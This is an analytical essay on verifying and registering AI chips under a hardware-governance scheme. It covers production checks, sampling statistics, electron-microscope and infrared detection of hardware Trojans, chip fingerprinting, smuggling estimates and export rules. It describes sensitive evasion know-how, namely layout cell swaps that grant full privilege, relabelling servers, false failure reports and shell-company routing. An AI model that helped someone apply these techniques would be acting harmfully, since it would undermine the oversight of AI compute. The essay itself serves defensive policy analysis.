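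Redundancy has two weaknesses. First, both processors follow the same specification, so a flaw in it, like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, would affect both. Second, either bloc could disable the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. The three-way majority vote that Petrie and Aarne suggest would reduce the second risk, but it requires a third manufacturer that each bloc trusts not to side with the other.

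Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want the enclosures to be as strong as possible. They don't recommend this for guarantee processors, because the bloc that built them might be able to restrict its rival's chips through a hidden flaw in the operating licence.

The routes can be combined. Existing firmware and processor logic are relatively easy to review, while the enclosure probably needs joint work. Redundancy seems most useful for the guarantee processor, where the blocs can agree on a specification but not on whom to trust to build it.

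### Following the chips through production

Once the parties have a design, they need to know that the factory is producing it. Aarne and Petrie propose a series of checks, run by an international body, the main member states, or both.

| Step | How it works | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Locked equipment | Factory machines produce only the approved design unless an international representative authorises another | Someone loads an altered design |
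| Independent testing | A party other than the manufacturer tests every guarantee processor | Manufacturing faults, and Trojans that affect ordinary behaviour |
| Random routing | Chips from each production line go to test sites chosen at random | A factory works with a corrupt test site |
| Observers | Cameras and a representative of each bloc monitor the site; staff undergo background checks | Insiders bypass the other controls |
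| Sealed transport | Parts travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging | Someone diverts or swaps parts on the way |
| Destructive sampling | Inspectors test and image a small random sample of finished devices | Hidden changes, or a self-disablement mechanism that doesn't trigger |
| Random allocation | Each buyer receives a random selection of devices | A buyer arranges to get a compromised batch |
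| Paid attacks | Authorised teams try to compromise the process and earn rewards if they succeed | Weaknesses that the overseers overlooked |

Locked equipment controls which pattern the factory prints, but it may not prevent subtle changes to the materials or processing. The protection also depends on the lock, which someone has to design and inspect.

Testing finds a Trojan only if a test triggers it. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, trying every possibility at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Measuring a chip's power use and other side effects can reveal an inactive Trojan, but only a fairly large one. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the detection limit at 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip. On an H100 with 80 billion transistors, a Trojan of fewer than 8 million transistors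 could escape detection. On a separate guarantee processor with, say, 100 million transistors, the limit would be 10,000 to 100,000, which is a good reason to keep that processor small. The paper also warns that a manufacturer could alter any extra circuits meant to detect Trojans.

Random routing can protect against a compromised test site. If an attacker controls one of four sites, the chance that ten compromised chips all go there is (1/4)<sup>10</sup>, or less than one in a million. The attacker would do better to corrupt the random choice. Rival blocs could guard against this by producing the random numbers together. Each bloc would pick a number and publish its hash, and they would reveal and combine the numbers only after all the hashes were public. If even one bloc picked its number at random, nobody could control the result, though a bloc could still disrupt the process by refusing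 to reveal its number.

Ordinary packaging would be a weak point. According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang's blog, most tamper-evident tape is for sale by the roll on grey markets, and holograms are easy to copy. Seals with a random pattern, such as glitter set in glue, are harder to forge, but the recipient needs a record of the original pattern and a reliable way to compare the seal with it.

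Random allocation protects against a buyer that wants compromised chips for its own use. A buyer of 10% of the output would receive only about 10% of the compromised chips and would need a way to identify them. Random allocation does not protect against a state that wants to spy on or disable other countries' chips, because that state benefits wherever the compromised chips end up.

The paid attacks would include attempts by intelligence agencies, and independent researchers could obtain randomly selected devices to test. Aarne and Petrie want the whole oversight process to be public. The most dangerous attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep out people who might find mistakes.

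To defeat these checks, an attacker would have to compromise several machines in front of observers, send the altered chips to a corrupt test site and then avoid detection in the final sampling. Aarne and Petrie think that even an imperfect version would make production a harder target than other parts of the system. This is plausible for changes made in the factory, but nobody has tried the full process. The checks also all depend on the approved design file. If an attacker replaces it before it reaches the parties, the locked machines, the test sites and the image analysts will all compare chips with the wrong reference. Each party therefore needs its own copy of the file from the day they approve it.

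### How many chips to sample

Suppose inspectors pick each finished device with probability p, independently of the others. A compromised device escapes selection with probability 1 − p, and n compromised devices all escape with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of selecting at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Aarne and Petrie give this formula in a footnote but describe it as the probability that inspectors sample none of the compromised devices. Their example correctly gives inspectors a 63% chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 compromised devices at a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000.

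Selection is not the same as detection. If inspectors recognise a compromised device with probability d, and their mistakes are independent, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − pd)<sup>n</sup>.

But mistakes may not be independent. If a certain type of Trojan is invisible to the microscope, it is invisible in every chip, so sampling more chips doesn't help. The table compares these cases at a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000.

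| Compromised chips | Perfect imaging | Imaging misses half of sampled chips at random | Half of all Trojan types are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 92% | 49.7% |

For a large batch, the type of error matters more than the error rate. Inspectors can offset random misses by sampling more chips, but an attacker who knows of a Trojan that inspection cannot detect will use it.

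Sampling works best against attackers who need many chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. If inspectors sampled 1 in every 1,000 chips, they would have an 87% chance of selecting at least one from a compromised batch of that size. For the 20 or so chips that might be enough to fine-tune such a model, the chance is 2%. For a single chip, which may be enough to steal a model, it is 0.1%.

To have a probability C of selecting at least one of n devices, inspectors need a sampling rate of

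p = 1 − (1 − C)<sup>1/n</sup>.

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten compromised devices, inspectors would need to sample about 26% of all devices. In a run of 100,000 devices worth $69,000 each, a 1 in 1,000 sample would destroy about $7 million of hardware, while a 26% sample would destroy $1.8 billion. Inspectors could save money by sampling guarantee processors before assembly, but that would not reveal a part swapped later. Aarne and Petrie suggest imaging only some of the sampled devices, which lowers the effective sampling rate. With a 1 in 1,000 sample, imaging only one in ten sampled devices would reduce the chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 compromised devices from 63% to 9.5%.

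### Comparing chips with their design files

The imaging usually relies on a scanning electron microscope. Technicians first have to remove layers of the chip, which destroys it. Designers build most logic from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one function. Seen from the back of the chip, each cell has a pattern of bright dots, which are vias, the vertical connections between layers. Software can compare the pattern at each position with the cell the design file specifies there.

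In the main public experiment, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner and colleagues compared images of four real chips with design files that had a few cells deliberately changed. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres (nm) to the more advanced 28 nm. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reports the original results and applies a new method to the same images.

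| Generation | Changes found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Changes found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method found 21 of the 24 changes, and all three misses were on the most advanced chip. The new method found every change. Dorschel and colleagues claim that it also gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show this only for the 90 nm and 28 nm chips. On the 65 nm chip, the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. The older method handled those images well, so the researchers recommend using both.

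Six changes per chip is a small test. A method that detects only 61% of changes would still find all six about 5% of the time. The 2023 team also chose its replacement cells more or less at random, whereas a real attacker would look for cells that resemble the originals.

#### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues therefore measured how similar the cells in each library look. They combined images of up to 50 copies of each cell to remove noise, aligned pairs of cells that have the same width but different functions, and calculated the share of vias that matched. If 12 of the 16 vias in two cells match, the score is 0.75. The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for 28 nm.

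The 28 nm library had five pairs of cells with identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs at 28 nm consisted of a cell and its logical opposite, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Better microscopes would reduce noise but would not distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places.

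To show the consequences, the researchers modified the layout of a small open-source processor. Their scenario assumes an attacker who can edit the design files on the way to the factory or inside it. Changing two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read secret keys. Some cells with different functions look alike, contrary to what had been assumed. The researchers did not manufacture the altered processors. This simple Trojan is also always active, so a test that attempts a forbidden operation would expose it. A version with a hidden trigger would require many more changes.

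Rekhi and colleagues rank manufacturers below designers partly because a manufacturer has to add extra hardware to a finished layout. The result weakens that reason, because replacing one cell with another of the same width adds no extra hardware. But the designer still has the advantage in choosing a rare trigger.

Designers can address this by avoiding the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nm. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Avoiding these cell types increased the area of the researchers' test design by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The parties to a flexHEG agreement could make avoiding them a condition of approving the design.

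#### What electron microscopes still miss

The remedy doesn't help against altered fabrication. A factory can change a transistor's behaviour through its doping, the impurities added to the silicon, without moving any vias. Special microscope techniques can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect these techniques to be expensive and hard to apply evenly across a whole chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

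AI chips are also made with processes several generations newer than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will look even more alike as they shrink, although they had only one 28 nm library to judge from. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 designers tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the best-optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. The contest tested layouts before manufacture, so it shows that Trojans can fit into modern layouts but not how often a microscope would find them.

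No one seems to have published a comparable imaging test of an AI chip built from chiplets, which are separate pieces of silicon in one package. Inspectors would have to image every chiplet and the connections between them, and a swapped chiplet might be a perfect copy of some other approved design. Until such a test is published, there is little basis for estimating d for a current AI chip.

Preparing and imaging the samples is a bigger obstacle than the analysis, because it requires much more expensive equipment and many hours of skilled work. Processing the images of the 28 nm chip took about a day on an ordinary laptop, including two to four hours of human review. About 20 hours of that went on locating the vias, which inspectors would have to repeat for every chip they image. They could reuse the reference pattern for each cell on other chips made with the same library.

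### Infrared inspection

Inspectors can use infrared light to examine a chip without destroying it. Silicon is transparent to wavelengths above roughly 1,000 nm, so a modified digital camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the chip. Huang (2023) developed this method, called IRIS, using light of about 1,050 nm. Inspectors can use it to count memory blocks and processor cores, but the wavelength limits the resolution to roughly a micrometre, which is much larger than a modern transistor.

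How much infrared imaging reveals depends on the chip's generation. According to bunniestudios, infrared images of a 130 nm chip are good enough for a rough count of its logic cells. On a 22 nm chip, a cell can be only a few pixels across, but the images can still rule out hidden additions of more than a couple of dozen flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Polishing that chip's rough back surface would have improved the result. On the most advanced chips, hundreds of extra gates might escape notice.

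Huang proposes combining the infrared images with a scan test, which loads patterns into the chip's registers and checks how the logic responds. A Trojan could detect the test and behave normally during it, but this would take extra circuits, and the images limit how many can be added unnoticed. A swap like the one Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated adds no circuits and would not show up in the images, so only the scan test could find it.

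Hidden memory is easier to rule out. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang estimates that an attacker could hide several kilobytes in an uninspected 22 nm chip, but at most a few dozen bytes, enough for a copy of a secret key, in one that has passed infrared inspection. He considers such an attack unlikely because the attacker would have to customise the memory at the factory and also hide the logic that uses it. But the effort may be worthwhile for a state attacking a guarantee processor whose key signs every claim.

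These estimates come mostly from the method's inventor, who also designed a chip for it. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* advertises a package made for infrared inspection, and bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes the chip as a mostly open 22 nm design for security applications. The chip shows that a manufacturer can make an inspectable security chip, but it is not an independent test of how many Trojans the method finds.

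Infrared inspection could complement destructive sampling because inspectors can examine every chip. If only ten chips in a run contain an extra block of memory, a 1 in 1,000 sample has a 1% chance of including any of them, whereas infrared images of the whole run should show all ten. Inspectors have to take the images before assembly, because the cooler and the secure enclosure will cover the back of the chip.

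Both kinds of imaging work better on chips made with older technology, which is a reason to put the guarantee processor on a separate chip of that kind. Huang argues that 22 nm and 28 nm chips are fast enough to store root keys and process data with them. Petrie and Aarne prefer to integrate the processor into the AI chip for supply-chain security, but that would put it on advanced silicon that inspectors can't yet check as well. A compromise would be to keep the identity key and signature checks on an older chip and build only the circuits that recheck calculations into the AI chip. The older chip would protect the key, but it could still sign a false claim if a Trojan had corrupted the results it received.

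## Registering chips and finding those outside the scheme

A chip that leaves the factory intact can still end up with someone who isn't allowed to have it. A register would record who has each chip and where it is, and inspections and penalties both depend on that record. US export controls give a fairly good idea of how such records fail, because exporters already have to document where their AI chips go, yet hundreds of thousands of chips have probably gone somewhere else.

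### One chip's record

The factory would enter the chip's serial number and, for a chip with a guarantee mechanism, the public key that matches its secret identity key. The seller would add the owner and the site. Later entries would record each transfer, each repair and the chip's destruction.

A chip's recorded location can be wrong from the first sale, even if nobody lies. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister says most of the chips recorded as sold to the country never enter it. Inspectors using a register based on invoice addresses would look for many of these chips in the wrong country.

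Resale gives a dishonest owner more opportunities to evade the register. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* describes a case in Taiwan, where the authorities accuse nine people of illegally exporting servers with Nvidia B300 chips. The group allegedly arranged to export 130 servers, of which 74 reached China, using shell companies and forged documents that gave Japan as the destination. Asking the buyer to confirm delivery would not have helped much, since the people who control a shell company can use it to send a false confirmation. The register would therefore also need to record who controls the buyer.

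After a chip is supposedly installed, someone can move its identity to another machine. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) recounts a US indictment that describes people using hairdryers to move serial-number labels from genuine servers to dummies. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee describes smugglers who duplicated serial numbers after hearing that an inspection was coming. The trick takes access to the servers and some cheap equipment, and it works because the inspector assumes that a label stays with its machine. An inspector who asked each chip to sign a fresh message with its identity key would expose an empty dummy immediately.

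Owners could remove chips less noticeably by falsely reporting that they had failed. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips fail each year, the owner reports about 1,000 failures, and that number varies by about 30 by chance. Twenty false reports would not stand out, and 20 chips might be enough to fine-tune a model like DeepSeek's V3. Aarne and Petrie therefore want owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Because a dead chip can't produce a cryptographic signature, the facility would need a physical way to identify it.

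Aarne and Petrie also suggest that devices log when they are on and off, so that owners have to explain any gaps. This would make it harder to remove a chip for a week of laboratory work, although an attacker who defeats the enclosure may also be able to edit the log.

### Registering data centres, factories and machines

A chip register can't reveal a chip that nobody entered. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose also registering the places where people make or use chips, and inspecting a random selection of those places. The first two columns of the table follow their proposal, and the third adds a description of a gap that each inspection would leave.

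| Registered item | What an inspection would establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with a guarantee mechanism | The registered owner still controls it, and it shows no signs of tampering | An absence between two visits |
| Unequipped AI chip | The registered owner still controls it, and it isn't part of a powerful unregistered cluster | A network link to chips at another site |
| Data centre | The building contains no unregistered AI clusters | A building that nobody registered |
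| Chip factory | The production lines aren't making unregistered AI chips | A customer that is a front for someone else |
| Chipmaking machine | It is at its registered factory, on its registered line | A machine that a state built for itself |

Factories are the easiest of these to cover. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants making chips more advanced than 14 nm as of 2023, so an inspectorate could keep staff at every one. But a factory can make its declared products and still supply a forbidden customer. CNAS (2025) mentions an investigation of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC over its role in making chips for Huawei, a Chinese company. The register would therefore have to list each production run's customer as well as its design.

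Registering chipmaking machines helps inspectors find undeclared factories. If a lithography machine, which projects circuit patterns onto silicon, is missing from its registered production line, inspectors have a reason to look for a secret factory. This works only while the state being inspected has to buy such machines from abroad.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

An owner who extracted a chip's identity key could ship the chip abroad and leave an ordinary computer behind to sign with the key in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by small physical differences from manufacturing, which nobody can copy off the chip as a file.

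Their method is a race. An Nvidia chip contains many processing units called streaming multiprocessors. The test program makes them compete to read and increase a shared counter, and the number each unit reads shows when it got its turn. The order differs from chip to chip. Repeating the race many times gives a long list of numbers, which is the fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints x and y, the verifier adds up the differences between corresponding entries:

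D = Σ|x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>|.

A small D suggests that the chip is the same one. The verifier also sends a random number, called a seed, that changes the timing of the race and therefore the fingerprint. Without the seed, an owner could record one correct fingerprint and replay it at every later check.

Tee and Happel tested 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They put eight of the ten runs in the register and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

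These are good results for a first attempt, but a register would need the method to perform much better. At an error rate of 1.2%, one round of checks on 100,000 chips would wrongly reject about 1,200. The paired result doesn't rule out a rate of 1.5%, or 1,500 errors, because the experiment was too small. The experiment also compared only 276 pairs of chips, while a fleet of 100,000 contains about 5 billion pairs. The owner of such a fleet could look for two chips similar enough that one could pass the checks for both.

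Registration also takes time. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds. Weekly checks for four years would use 208 seeds, and eight runs per seed would occupy each new chip for about 80 minutes, which seems manageable. The running time is a bigger problem if the verifier also uses the reply's delay to estimate the chip's distance. An owner who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel an extra 4,300 km in each direction.

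#### Stability and copying

The H200 experiment didn't establish whether fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use. Other chips provide some encouraging evidence. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that timing patterns on two Blackwell chips barely changed under heavy load, with a correlation of at least 0.9998 between readings. However, the two chips were different products, which made them easy to tell apart. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two chips of the same model, which is a harder test. Their average memory delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across each chip differed enough to separate them every time, although two chips are a small sample.

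Ageing does not necessarily make a chip's fingerprint unusable. Earlier studies of PUFs found that temperature, voltage and age change about 1% to 5% of the bits, according to *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026). In an ideal 128-bit fingerprint, a 5% error rate changes about six bits, while two unrelated chips differ in about 64. Fingerprints from race timings are less consistent, and Tee and Happel saw occasional large variations even between runs on the same chip.

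The hardest question is whether an attacker could simulate a chip, or predict its answers from other chips' answers. Tee and Happel have no proof that this is impossible. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs so that the owner can't prepare for all of them.

Some fingerprints identify only a chip's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences that are the same for every chip of one model. This would reveal that a cheaper card had replaced the declared one, but not that one H200 had been swapped for another.

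Fingerprinting programs require no changes to a chip, so a register could include older chips that have no guarantee mechanism. However, a matching fingerprint doesn't rule out tampering, because the silicon stays the same when an owner disables the rule-checking.

### How many chips have gone missing

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. According to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, an intermediary bought servers worth about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often confuse the two figures. At the B300's US price of $69,000, $510 million would buy about 7,400 chips, more than three times the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

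On 1 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers worth more than $300 million. The servers were allegedly shipped in 2023 and 2024 through countries including Malaysia and Singapore, with false documents about the final users. None of the US defendants had been convicted when Diario TI reported on the cases. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs had begun investigating several companies suspected of making false declarations about server purchases.

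Court cases reveal only the smuggling that investigators find. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, tries to estimate the total in H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, the median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end is 18 times the number of chips in Meta's Llama 3 training run.

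Other methods give results that are hard to compare directly:

- CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.
- Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.
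- The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this to as many as 1.5 million B200 chips, but the number would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and the rest of the servers.
- Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, used trade, company and Chinese government records. Diario TI puts the diverted shipments in it at 50, worth about $13.4 million.

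Kondi's total is tiny because it includes only shipments that can be identified in public documents. The trade gap covers far more goods, but countries can record goods in transit differently, so the missing $3.2 billion may not all be smuggled chips. Juniewicz wrote both the trade analysis and Epoch AI's smuggling study, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between studies by different authors would be.

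#### Nvidia's position

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. He once said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes and would not fit in a pocket, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. The company called claims of smuggling "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' summary of AFP's reporting, *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

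Servers are heavy, but freight companies can ship them. If prosecutors can prove the allegations in the Supermicro indictment, that case alone involves too much equipment to call smuggling insignificant. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, because it was lobbying to sell more chips in China. The sceptics have a point about the totals, since the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom and the estimate depends on guesses about undetected smuggling. Nor is every chip in China necessarily smuggled. According to data released by a House committee, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. A register would have to record these licences to distinguish approved shipments from smuggled ones.

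A register would also need people to check it. CNAS found that the enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, had fallen in real terms even as its responsibilities grew.

### Deciding which chips count

Aarne and Petrie use the US export classification 3A090 as a proof that governments can define AI chips well enough to regulate them. The classification relies mainly on total processing performance, or TPP:

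TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800.

A fixed threshold gives manufacturers a reason to design chips just below it. The first US export threshold, from October 2022, applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections, and DeepSeek could buy it legally. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by removing the condition on connection speed.

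The revised rule also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. If a manufacturer cut the H100 design into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main threshold, but the density would still be about 19.5, so the rule would cover them. The chips would escape the rule only at about a tenth of the original size, and the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many.

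Aarne and Petrie judge that the 2023 version of the definition covered the relevant chips, because people evading the controls largely switched from legal workarounds to smuggling. They would set a lower threshold for registration than for stricter measures, because registration imposes little burden and makes it easier to extend oversight later.

#### More efficient training

Critics object that algorithms improve, so developers need less computing power each year to reach a given capability, and any fixed threshold becomes too high. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements help developers with the most chips, who will therefore stay ahead and can use their models to build defences. This reply is persuasive if the most capable models are always the most dangerous, but weaker if a capability such as designing a pathogen is dangerous even when others have it too and defences are slow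 to arrive.

#### Training over the internet

A developer could also try to avoid data centres altogether, for example by training a model on a large number of home computers. Aarne and Petrie think this is unlikely ever to be feasible for models near the state of the art.

Results since then mostly support them, though the trend is against them. In 2025 Prime Intellect used computers around the world to further train a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In 2026 a group using the Bittensor blockchain network released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained from scratch over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Meta used about 80 times as many to train the largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

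Participants in the Covenant run mostly contributed servers with data-centre chips, so the run is weak evidence that gaming computers could handle such training. A rule-breaker could instead spread a run across a few dozen modest sites, each too small to count as a data centre under the register's rules. Aarne and Petrie expect flexHEG devices to detect distributed training, but chips without those devices would remain a problem. Inspectors would need to know how many chips each owner controls in total, as well as the size of each cluster.

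### Chips that stay put while the user is elsewhere

Even an accurate register may not show who is using the chips. A company in Shenzhen, for example, can rent a cluster in Malaysia and log in from its own offices. Until late 2026 this was generally legal under US rules, which focused on where chips went and who bought them. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced chips. These subsidiaries could avoid the requirement by renting chips from someone else.

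The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and rented chips together already provide almost half of it.

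The Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed shows how the two routes can overlap. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), and rented chips to Chinese customers. Investigators also suspect it of diverting some to China, which it denies. An inspector could rule out diversion by finding every chip in its rack, but the inspection would not reveal anything about the customers.

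On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule aimed at both routes. Companies now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* notes an exemption for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States, if they meet reporting requirements. Data centres outside the United States also need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. Operators must find out who ultimately owns their customers.

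The limit for remote access is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. That is about 760 H100s, enough to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months. The rule counts digitally linked data centres together. A customer that rented from several unrelated operators might still stay below the limit at each, because one operator can't easily see what another is providing.

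Guarantee mechanisms could help with rented chips, since a chip can sign a statement about its workload wherever the user is. But identifying the person behind a rented account requires company records and investigators, and a shell company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them.

### Chips without a guarantee mechanism

Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in flexHEG would displace older chips 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins serious work on it. If that work began in January 2027, chips without flexHEG would stop being useful for frontier development between September 2030 and the end of 2034. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how long the design would take.

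The rest depends on how fast the world adds computing power. If the installed total grows by a factor of g each year, and every new chip is equipped, the unequipped share after t years is

1/g<sup>t</sup>.

This assumes that all the old chips keep running.

| Yearly growth | Unequipped share after 2.7 years | After 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total doubles | 15% | 7% |
| Total grows by 40% | 40% | 27% |

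Even in the faster case, the old chips only become a small part of a much larger total, and a few thousand of them could still train a model like V3.

#### Census and retrofitting

Governments could deal with existing chips sooner by counting them or adding guarantee mechanisms to them. Aarne and Petrie would start a census from chipmakers' sales records and existing government registers. They expect it to cover a very high share of chips because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of them in a limited number of large data centres.

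A census can find almost all chips and still miss many. O'Gara and colleagues cite a study that put Nvidia's data-centre shipments in 2023 at 3.76 million chips. A census that found 99% of them would miss 37,600, more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Smuggled chips would be more likely to be missed because their buyers have a reason to hide them, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments may get companies to falsify their records. The smuggling estimates suggest that a census would be least complete in China, where rivals would most want it to be accurate. An amnesty for owners who declare smuggled chips might help, but it would reward the smuggling.

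A retrofit does more than a census, because it makes it possible to verify what an old chip did or limit what it can do. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a guarantee processor in a spare expansion slot, or using it to replace the network card or the controller that manages the server. Third parties could develop such a device without the chipmaker's help, and it could be used in countries that aren't allowed to buy the newest chips. But a separate device is easier to detach from the chip than one on the same silicon, so the two need to be enclosed together.

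A census has to come first, since nobody can recall a chip without knowing who has it. It is also useful on its own, because an authority that knows where 37,600 chips are can send inspectors even if the chips have no built-in reporting. Retrofitting seems most worthwhile for large clusters of recent chips, where a few cooperative owners could bring a lot of computing power into the scheme.

#### Secret production and stockpiles

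Registering factories and machines would make it harder for a state to produce unequipped chips in secret. A state could still produce them openly, so Aarne and Petrie expect countries to keep renegotiating the thresholds.

A buyer could build a stockpile without a factory by acquiring legal unequipped chips in small lots through several companies and bringing them together later. The register would help only if someone added up the holdings of companies with the same owner and inspectors checked that the chips were still in separate places.

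#### Gaming cards

Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than its data-centre chips for AI work and may offer better value. Aarne and Petrie would probably still exempt them. They think there are too few to build a stockpile at frontier scale, and that anyone who bought a large share would be conspicuous. States and large companies that tried this would risk discovery by data-centre inspectors or intelligence agencies. If necessary, distributors could provide documents for a random sample of sales to show that the cards went to ordinary customers.

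O'Gara and colleagues cite a report of Chinese factories dismantling Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming cards and rebuilding them in a form better suited to AI servers. This weakens the assumption that gaming cards will stay with gamers if there is demand for them in data centres, though it doesn't show that anyone has built a frontier cluster from them.

Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals could use gaming cards to run or fine-tune models, but expect the danger to be limited because criminals would not have the weights of powerful models. That depends on developers keeping the weights secret, and several Chinese companies publish theirs. Once the weights of powerful models are public, restricting new cards would achieve little because recalling those already in people's homes would be impractical.

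### What intelligence services add

While registers and inspections start from a list of declared sites, intelligence officers can start from people who might want to cheat and look for what they are building. Aarne and Petrie suggest that agencies would watch for unexplained new buildings on satellite images and sudden changes in AI researchers' habits, investigate possible front companies, and try to infiltrate rival agencies and armed forces.

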